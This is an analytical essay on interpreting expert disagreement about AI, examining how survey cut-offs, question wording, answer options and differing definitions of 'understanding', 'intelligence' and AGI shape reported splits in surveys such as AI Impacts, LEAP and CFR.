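A finance ministry might plan its budget around two forecasts, one for slow AI and one for fast AI. If Karger and colleagues are right, those forecasts would leave out most of what economists disagree about. Within the rapid scenario alone, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. That range is twice as wide as the gap between the median rapid forecast and the median overall forecast. The ministry should also plan for different economic responses within each scenario. Compounded to 2050, the growth economists expect under rapid AI would make the US economy about 25% larger than their overall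 forecast implies.

The ministry should also look for evidence on how fast firms will adopt AI and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. News that a model has passed another difficult test is little help in predicting either. Employment data are more directly relevant but hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues describe a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was only weakly related to which firms had adopted AI. A ministry that can match payroll records to firms' use of AI could help determine what caused these falls.

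Expert advice is also more useful on some questions than on others. For growth to 2030, about 84% of the variance comes from economists' doubt about their own forecasts, so choosing between economists would remove little of the uncertainty. For labour force participation in 2050, which matters for both tax revenue and benefits, disagreement between economists accounts for 40% of the variance, so the ministry has more to gain from hearing the two sides argue.

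### Two groups who are not very confident

By contrast, Brandt and Segal report that when CFR asked foreign policy experts about frontier AI in 2035, their answers clustered towards each end of the slider. Only 10% of the answers fell between 40 and 60, compared with about 20% if they had been spread evenly.

The headline figures, 46% for a few actors and 54% for dozens, may make the two groups look further apart than they are, because they are the shares on either side of the midpoint. The slider had no labels between its two ends. Someone who expected about ten builders might have put the mark just short of the middle, and CFR would have counted that person among those expecting two or three.

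The experts were also not very confident, though Brandt and Segal give no figures. Nobody can calculate how much of the variance comes from disagreement, because CFR didn't ask for ranges. Suppose the two groups centred on 20 and 80. If each expert's own uncertainty had a standard deviation of 10 points, disagreement would account for 90% of the variance. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would account for only half. The survey found two groups of best guesses, which is weaker evidence of a deep division than two groups of convinced experts would be.

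CFR attributes the split to rival views of scaling laws, the predictable gains that come from building larger models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that many leaders of frontier labs expect these laws to keep holding. The explanation is plausible, but it is CFR's interpretation. Respondents were not asked about scaling, or to explain their answer to this question. Someone could also expect scaling to continue and still think dozens of governments will pay for it.

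The published results show a difference by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 and over. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration, which would have reversed the majority. Older experts may doubt scaling more, or may be thinking of earlier technologies that spread widely. CFR could learn more by asking older and younger respondents what they expect the best model of 2035 to cost.

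### What each pattern suggests

A split into two confident camps suggests that the experts hold rival models, and evidence might decide between them. If most of the experts are unsure, that suggests the evidence is missing, although some who answer 50% may only mean that they have no idea. Either way, the minister might learn more from a trial than from another debate.

The same trial would affect the two panels differently. Suppose the result is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and all the experts accept this. On the panel where everyone began at 50%, all move to 90%. On the panel with two camps, those at 90% move to about 99%, but those at 10% only reach 50%, so the average is about 74%. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring the skeptics to 90%. But the camps may not accept the same likelihood ratio, just as LEAP's experts drew opposite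 conclusions from the same few years of progress. The minister should ask both sides to commit to a ratio before the trial begins.

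## How question wording creates or hides a split

Before the minister asks why her experts are split, she should check whether the split comes from the wording of the question. Survey writers choose where to draw the line between the two sides, whether people answer in percentages or in years, and which answers to offer. These choices can make a broad spread of opinion look like two opposed halves, or hide a real division.

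### Cut-offs and medians

In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The median answer was 5%, and any set of answers divides roughly in half at its median, so this result doesn't by itself show that the field is split into two camps.

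Suppose the minister's 100 experts give probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 20%. Half give at least 10%, three quarters give at least 5%, and a quarter give at least 15%. Depending on the cut-off she chooses, she could report an even split, a majority or a minority from the same answers, even though these experts form no camps. A cut-off can also hide camps that do exist. If half of her experts say 2% and the other half say 60%, she could truthfully report that all of them see at least a 1% chance of danger.

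Grace and colleagues asked about an AI catastrophe in four ways. Everyone got a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Each person also got one of three randomly chosen questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What respondents gave a probability for | People answering | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
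|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A newspaper could report the 38% as a clear minority and the 51% as an even split. The higher figure is also odd, because it is for extinction through losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by all routes together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. One possible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

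The doubled median exaggerates the difference, though. Most people chose round numbers. On the question about AI advances in general, the median was 5% but 47% of people answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% answered between 5% and 10%. An increase from 47% to 51% in the share answering at least 10% was therefore enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Chance alone could produce a difference that small in samples of this size, although the same two questions also had medians of 5% and 10% in the smaller 2022 survey.

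When people answer in round numbers, it also matters whether a cut-off includes the number itself. Grace and colleagues describe the same results as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be right for the question about losing control, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been above that too. The share who gave more than 10% may have been much smaller.

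A share can also change a lot while the median stays the same. On the question about long-run effects, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Someone who followed only the share would conclude that an evenly divided field had become skeptical within a year.

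The choice of cut-off also matters when answers are in words. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far people's worries about AI's future risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Counting only those two answers makes researchers look fairly evenly divided over whether the worries are mistaken, but including the 29% who chose "somewhat" raises the share to 84%.

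### Years, tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and one wording of the question produced a forecast twice as far away as the other. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The other half estimated the chance that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057.

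Respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. Yet only one group's forecasts put the chance of such machines by 2050 above 50%. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, so some of the spread in the individual forecasts must come from the form of the question rather than from what researchers believe about AI.

An even larger gap appeared between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 others the same question about every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. But an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can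 do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

The researchers could conclude that something about the questions caused most of this gap. They had assigned people to the questions at random, and the gap was at least 69 years in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023), so chance is a poor explanation. They could not tell which feature of the questions was responsible, because several differed at once. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

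The respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks. If so, some of the gap reflects a real difference in what they were forecasting rather than a framing effect. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers behind LEAP, defends this possibility in a discussion of Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). To test it, AI Impacts would have to change one feature at a time, for example by asking about occupations without the list of jobs.

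The gap also doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues tried a third approach, asking researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations, but it concerns single areas of AI and assumes a constant rate of progress.

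The minister could easily run into the same problem. If she asks when AI will be able to do everything a benefits clerk does, she may get a much earlier date than if she asks when AI will be able to replace benefits clerks. If one department asks the first question and another asks the second, they may believe their advisers disagree.

### Percentages and odds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and debated their answers. The institute also questioned members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the institute asked.

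These answers came from non-experts, whom the tournament's report describes as 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview that his team recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). They first answered in percentages, giving a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These medians fell between the estimates of the superforecasters and those of the experts.

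The team then showed the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, about 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and about 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. It asked people to answer by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Half of the sample gave extinction from any cause a chance of at least 5% when asked for a percentage, but half gave it a chance of 1 in 15 million or less when asked for odds.

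The test changed the form of the answer and the list of examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the team later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks they may have had little idea what such small probabilities mean, or may only have wanted to convey that the risk is very low.

Percentages can be just as misleading. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at around 15%. Many people who worry about AI would consider that number high. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it.

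AI researchers who say 5% probably don't mean one in several million. AI Impacts points out that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than the others', although they had had more time to compare the risk with other unlikely events. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among researchers, but they don't show how small. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters.

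Researchers can test how well people estimate small risks that are already known, even though nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against the outcome. Karger suggests asking people for the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge, once as a percentage and once as odds, to see which form gives more accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that the form affects accuracy.

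### What LEAP asked about rapid progress

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. On average, respondents predicted that 23% of the panel would later vote for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these predicted vote shares as probabilities.

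In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the forum writer titotal shows why it matters which of these a person is estimating. A hypothetical panelist, Ana, gives rapid progress a 23% chance and groups all other outcomes as "not rapid". She doesn't fully trust the panel's judgement. She thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

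If someone asks Ana how likely rapid progress is, she should say 23%. If they ask how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, she should say 36%. That is the chance that the panel correctly chooses "rapid" (23% × 90%, or about 21%) plus the chance that it chooses "rapid" by mistake (77% × 20%, or about 15%).

LEAP asked for a share of the panel, not for either of these probabilities. Suppose there are 57 panelists, and Ana expects about 51 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 11 if it isn't. (The post gives 49 and 13, but its results fit 51 and 11.) Her best answer depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which penalises large misses heavily, so she should give the average of the two numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. That is about 20 people, or 35% of the panel. If LEAP used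 the plain difference instead, she should give the more likely number, 11.

| What Ana estimates | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The share of the panel choosing "rapid", scored by squared difference | 35% |
| The share of the panel choosing "rapid", scored by plain difference | about 20% |

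Working backwards from an answer to a belief is even harder. Suppose another panelist, Ben, also expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. If he predicts a share of 23%, he must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If he trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same prediction would mean he gives it a 23% chance. A prediction of 50% is just as ambiguous, because it may come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects the panel to agree afterwards on whether it happened, or from someone who expects the panelists to answer at random whatever happens.

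The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and nobody knows how many panelists worked through them. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, later admitted misreading the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes.

The institute had corrected its report by early December 2025, but it defended the question because the organisers can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score every forecast, even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger added that people with fixed opinions can still make useful predictions about what others will say. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens may know that most colleagues won't. Titotal accepts that scoring is valuable but replies that a single number can't separate a person's own view from what they expect the panel to say, and recommends asking for both. Karger also objected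 that the error hardly affects a long report whose main findings are each supported by several pieces of evidence. Titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

The error may not have changed the results much, even for this question. In February 2026, when LEAP's experts were asked about similar scenarios, they gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%. But that figure isn't an average, and it comes from a later round, so it can't show what the experts believed when they first answered.

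### Middle options and missing options

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Among those who took a side, about twice as many agreed as disagreed. A headline saying that only half of researchers think AGI is inevitable would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that the other half disagreed.

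In Michael and colleagues' survey on whether language models can understand language, 51% of respondents also agreed, but the survey had no middle option, so the other 49% disagreed. If O'Donovan and colleagues had left out the middle option too, the share agreeing could have been anywhere from 51%, if every neutral researcher had disagreed, to 76%, if every one had agreed.

Adding a middle option can even change which side is ahead. Suppose 30 of the minister's experts agree strongly that a system is safe, 21 agree weakly, 9 disagree weakly and 40 disagree strongly. Without a middle option, the panel calls the system safe by 51 to 49. If everyone with a weak opinion moves to a neutral option, 40 call it unsafe, 30 call it safe and 30 are neutral. Michael and colleagues still had a reasonable motive for making respondents choose, since a neutral option lets respondents avoid a hard question.

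Grace and colleagues included a middle option when they asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. They found that 35% wanted slower progress, 39% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. Someone who left out the middle group could correctly report that researchers are almost evenly split between slowing down and speeding up. It would be equally correct to report that over 60% do not want faster progress, or that over 60% do not want slower progress. About 80% chose the current speed or a "somewhat" faster or slower one, so most researchers were not far apart.

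A list of options can also leave out extreme outcomes. Bouchard's first complaint about the LEAP question was that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, and that no option described less. People may take the slowest option as the lowest reasonable forecast and adjust their answers upwards. Murphy replied that the question asked only for the best match, so anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow". Murphy also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

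Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the experts can't have found the slow scenario too ambitious, since they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that this proves little, because if the scenario had received 95%, a defender could have said that the wording hadn't misled the experts. To settle this, the institute would need to give some panelists a list with a slower option and compare the results.

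### Assumptions built into a question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. He thought someone could use almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

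The assumption can change which side of the cut-off a researcher falls on. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone does. Asked to assume the machines exist, this researcher answers 10% and is counted among those who see a substantial risk. But the researcher's estimate of the chance that both happen is only 5%, which is below the cut-off. A report that leaves out the assumption makes the researcher's estimate look twice as high as it is.

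The assumption can't explain all of the high answers. Only the question about long-run effects includes it, and that question produced the lowest share giving at least 10%. The shares for the three extinction questions, which don't include it, ranged from 41% to 51%. Dietterich's broader concern, that asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible, is harder to dismiss, because everyone who answered an extinction question had already seen extinction mentioned as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

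Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The questionnaire was also less one-sided than Dietterich's criticism suggests. The question about long-run effects asked respondents to assign probabilities to five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers would be one way to test Dietterich's concern.

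A vague question can also hide disagreement, as Van Erven's objection suggests. The three extinction questions combine literal extinction with a permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to each, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Two researchers who both answer 10% may therefore be worried about different outcomes.

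The questions about everyday dangers have a similar weakness. Eighty-six percent of researchers thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues note that a danger may deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and that their results can't separate the two. The 86% could therefore include people who disagree sharply about how likely the harm is.

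### Checking a reported split

If an adviser tells the minister that experts are evenly split, the minister should first ask for the exact question, the answer options, and how many experts chose each. She can then check how the split changes when the cut-off moves one step up or down. If 50% of a panel answer 10% or more, but 80% answer 5% or more and 20% answer 15% or more, the even split depends mostly on the choice of cut-off. She should also count anyone the percentages leave out. If a fifth of the panel called the question ill-posed and the rest divided evenly, each side has 40% of the panel, not 50%.

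She should then look for another version of the question and compare the results. If one wording gives 52% and another gives 70%, she shouldn't treat the 52% as a finding that the field is divided. She can also compare the answers to opposite statements. The share of experts who agree that the system will give seriously wrong advice to more than one claimant in a hundred, and the share who agree that it will do so to one in a hundred or fewer, should add up to about 100%, even if different experts answer each question. If both statements get 65% agreement, some experts are agreeing with whatever statement they see.

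If there is only one version, the minister can write a second and assign her experts to the two at random. With 50 experts in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of almost 20 percentage points, so she would detect only large effects. A survey of 1,000 people could detect a difference of about 6 points. With a small panel, it may be more useful to have a few people think aloud while they answer, as AI Impacts does before its surveys. She would hear whether they had overlooked an assumption or mistaken a share of people for a probability.

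Such tests sometimes show very little effect. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a trial in which people predicted the findings of three studies in development economics. The researchers randomly varied the example values people saw, the units, whether people typed a number or moved a slider, and the slider's range. The forecasts were generally stable, although the slider's range made some difference. If the minister's experts still divide evenly after she changes the wording, the cut-off and the options, she has much better reason to think they disagree about the system itself.

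## Different definitions and questions without a settled answer

An even split that persists however the question is worded can still come from different definitions of a word. Suppose half of the minister's experts say a system "understands" when it does a clerk's job well, and the other half say so only when it has some contact with the world its words describe. They will divide evenly even if they all expect the same behaviour from it. The question may also have no settled answer, in which case the minister could wait for one indefinitely.

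### What the 2022 vote asked

Michael and colleagues found a 51% to 49% split on the statement that some "generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

It takes very little to make this statement true. A single model is enough, it need not exist yet, and it has to understand language in only one non-trivial sense. A researcher who thought that no system of the time understood anything could still agree. There is also no limit on what counts as enough data. In another statement, about whether larger versions of existing methods could solve any important problem in the field, Michael and colleagues allowed only resources "that could come to exist this century". Here, one respondent might have pictured all the text on the internet and another an endless supply.

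The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined because they feared that a definition would beg the question or strike some respondents as wrong. They told respondents to answer according to how the field should use the word, so the results partly reflect opinions about what it ought to mean. Many respondents commented that they would have preferred a definition, though only 3% to 5% called any of the statements about understanding ill-posed.

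Two hypothetical respondents, Clara and Omar, agree about everything a large text-only model could do. They expect it to summarise, translate and answer questions about an unfamiliar letter. They also expect it to make odd mistakes about physical objects, which they know it has never seen or touched. Clara thinks that handling unfamiliar sentences correctly is a non-trivial kind of understanding, so she agrees that such a model could understand language. Omar thinks that "bread" means nothing to a system that has encountered only other words, so he disagrees. They add one vote to each side of the split, and no experiment on the model would change either vote.

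They might also interpret "could" differently. Suppose Omar adopts Clara's meaning of "understand", and both believe that a model would need a thousand times more text than people have ever written. Clara agrees with the statement because it assumes the model has enough data, while Omar disagrees because nobody could ever supply that much.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents did have different meanings in mind. When Michael and colleagues asked about models trained on images or sensor data as well as text, 67% agreed that such models could understand language. At least roughly one respondent in six therefore accepted that statement but not the one about text alone. Some of them probably share Omar's view that words need a connection to the world, though others may expect a model with more kinds of data to be more capable. Only 36% thought that text-only tests can measure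 understanding, so many of those who believed a text-only model could understand language must have meant something such tests cannot measure.

People's answers were related to their views on which methods will work, so the word probably doesn't explain the whole split. Those who agreed were more likely to think that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and less likely to think that solving some important problems will require building linguistic theory into the systems (−0.38). Michael and colleagues warn that answers may reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", so some respondents may have been siding with a familiar camp. Even so, the vote most likely mixes a real dispute about language models with a dispute about a word, and nobody measured how much each contributed.

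### A vote from before ChatGPT

The vote records what researchers believed about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. The nearest later result comes from *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, a survey by Bertram Højer and colleagues that 303 researchers completed between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents saw a list of 13 qualities and chose which ones current systems such as ChatGPT lack. Only 36% said the systems lack understanding. Højer and colleagues present this as a change since the even split of 2022.

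The two figures are hard to compare. The 2022 statement concerned what some text-only model could do one day, while the later question concerned what existing systems lack. The later survey also included many people outside language research, such as neuroscientists and psychologists. And leaving a box unticked doesn't mean that a respondent thinks the systems have that quality. In the same list, 47% left embodiment unticked, although ChatGPT has no body, so the 64% who left understanding unticked can't all be counted as believing that the systems understand. Opinion may well have changed a lot since 2022, but to measure the change, someone would have to put the original statement to the same kind of researchers again.

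### Agreeing on what "intelligence" requires

Højer and colleagues were mainly interested in the word "intelligence". They condensed 72 published definitions and other literature into a list of criteria, most with a one-line explanation. Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered to their use of the word, and later the ones they thought current systems lack.

| Criterion | Matters for intelligence | Current systems lack it |
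|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning (logical inference) | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Understanding (left undefined) | 57% | 36% |
| Consciousness (left undefined) | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment (being in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

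Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems are intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. When picking out intelligent beings and machines from a list, respondents chose chatbots like ChatGPT more often than amoebas but less often than ants.

The researchers widely agreed on what intelligence requires, and generalisation was their most popular criterion. But they were almost evenly split on whether current systems meet it, with 54% saying that these systems lack generalisation and 46% not saying so. Much of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of "generalise" rather than "intelligent".

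The survey also helps explain why students are much more willing than senior researchers to call current systems intelligent. Højer and colleagues found almost no differences between career stages in the criteria people chose, so the gap probably comes from different opinions of the systems rather than different definitions. This assumes that both groups mean the same thing by each criterion, which the researchers can't be certain of. For example, a student might count an unseen exam paper as a new type of situation when a professor might not.

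Some people found intelligence too difficult to define. Another 86 respondents began the survey without finishing it, and many left just before the questions about intelligence. Among those who finished, several objected to the yes-or-no format. One wrote that no threshold separates "intelligent" from "unintelligent" systems.

### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Definitions matter even more when people forecast a date, because every extra condition can delay it. In LEAP's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

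Suppose an expert expects AI to reach this standard in 95% of desk jobs by 2035, in the rest by 2045, and at an affordable price by 2050. The expert could honestly give any of these years as the date AGI will arrive, depending on whether the definition requires AI to meet the standard in every desk job and at an affordable price. Two experts with these same beliefs could therefore give opposite answers on whether AGI will exist by 2040.

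The panel's forecasts show how far apart such milestones can be. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The same panel's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century at all. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the software milestone and 2047 for AGI. Many people would call a system that reliably does a full day of skilled work "general", and by their definition the panel's AGI forecasts would be about two decades too late.

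The institute's June 2026 announcement also contains two definitions. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote raises the human standard from the top tenth to the best, but drops the limit on cost and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. A system that beats the best people at most tasks but fails completely as a judge would satisfy only the footnote, while one that beats nine in ten professionals in every occupation within the cost limit, but rarely the best one, would satisfy only the main text. A reader who knows only one of the definitions could misjudge the forecast in either direction.

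Some definitions of AGI have little to do with ability. Højer and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI tied one to profits. By that definition, a system could qualify by making enough money, but most of their respondents would presumably want to know whether it can generalise and reason. If the minister's advisers quote different dates for AGI, she should compare their definitions before she weighs their arguments. She should also check the definitions behind Grace and colleagues' forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

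### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to detect disputes that are only about the meaning of a word. The two sides stop using the word and try to find a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. Otherwise, it was probably verbal. But Chalmers notes that some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express them. In those cases, failing to find such a sentence doesn't show that the dispute was verbal.

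Clara and Omar would have nothing left to argue about if they had to give up "understand" and close relatives such as "comprehend" and "grasp", because they already agree on what the model will do and on what it has never touched. They could also split the word into two senses, one for using language correctly and another for connecting words to things. Both would then say that the model has the first ability and lacks the second, and they would only have to choose which one to call "understanding". That choice can still matter if a law reserves certain jobs for systems that "understand", but it is for lawmakers to make.

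Other researchers would still disagree after the ban, for example about unfamiliar cases. A pessimist may expect a benefits system to fail when a claimant's circumstances differ from anything in its training data, while an optimist expects it to work. The minister can test this without using the disputed word. Her staff could rewrite a claimant's letter in completely different words, keeping every fact, and check that the advice stays the same. Then they could change only one small fact that reverses the claimant's entitlement and check that the advice changes.

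A second disagreement is about how the model reaches its answers. Two researchers may accept the same test scores but disagree about whether the model works from the facts of the claim or exploits accidental patterns, such as phrases that usually appear in successful claims. The difference matters because a shortcut can work in every test and fail when the rules change. Højer and colleagues describe interpretability research, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, as one way to investigate which of these a model is doing. If researchers know the correct reasoning steps, they can look for them inside the model.

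Omar's point about contact with the world may survive too, if he turns it into a prediction, such as that a model trained with cameras and robot arms will avoid some mistakes that no amount of text would cure. Clara can disagree, and experiments can show who is right. But if Omar accepts that the two models would behave identically and still insists that only one understands, he is either recommending a use of the word or talking about something like inner experience. Chalmers considers consciousness a likely exception to his test, because a question about it could be real even though nobody can restate it in other terms.

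### When a question has no settled answer

Banning a word works when the two sides can find better questions to ask. Sometimes even the best version of a question has no settled answer, and whether more research would help depends on why it is unsettled.

The simplest reason a question may have no settled answer is that one of its terms is vague. A statement such as "this system is intelligent" can be true on some precise readings and false on others. If it is true on all reasonable readings, the vagueness does no harm. But a system that handles every familiar kind of claim and fails on most unfamiliar ones is intelligent on one reading and not on another, and everybody may already know the relevant facts. More research can establish whether the statement is true on each reading, but not which reading to use. The minister has to choose the one that fits her purpose. She shouldn't treat a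 statement that is true on three of five readings as 60% likely, because there is no hidden fact about which reading is right.

A question can also be open because the outcome depends on choices that nobody has made yet. How many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035 depends partly on what governments fund and restrict, and on whether companies publish their models. Unlike a vague question, this one will eventually have an answer, and experts can sensibly give probabilities in the meantime. Research can show what is likely to follow from each choice and, much less reliably, help predict the choices themselves. Someone who will make one of those choices should not treat the experts' split as a forecast of her own behaviour. The minister could ask how many countries would have frontier AI if hers paid for a public system, and how many would if it didn't, instead of asking how many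 will have it.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. This claim is hard to judge because whether people build AGI depends partly on what they decide, so respondents had to consider whether any realistic set of decisions could prevent it. The question also gave no date, as Tech Brew (2025) points out, so a researcher who expects AGI next year and one who expects governments to delay it by a century could both agree that it is inevitable.

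Sometimes all the available evidence fits both answers to a question. Whether AI systems are conscious is a clear example. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any, so its statements are weak evidence. Consciousness depends only on how a system processes information according to some theories, but requires a living body according to others. Supporters of the two views could agree about every output and internal calculation of a model and still reach opposite conclusions.

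Surveys reflect this uncertainty about what is possible, but show more agreement about present systems. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while about 3% said the same of systems that existed then. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 63% ticked consciousness as something current systems lack, the highest figure for any of the criteria. However, respondents each applied their own definition, and an unticked box is as hard to interpret for consciousness as it is for understanding.

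More research on consciousness would help up to a point. Experiments on people and animals can count against some theories, and studies of AI models can show whether they have the features that a particular theory requires. A researcher who puts the probability at 25% now could then have good reason to move to 5% or 60%. But if two theories predict the same observations in every possible experiment, no result will favour one over the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true of the leading theories, so it would be premature to call the question unanswerable.

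Finally, a question may depend on values. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents also disagreed about whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew, four in ten said it should not, and 29% said it should. Two of these researchers could agree that rapid development would bring a certain medical treatment five years sooner and put a million people out of work. They could still disagree about whether to develop AI rapidly if one gave more weight to the patients and the other to the workers, and no discovery about AI would oblige either to change their mind.

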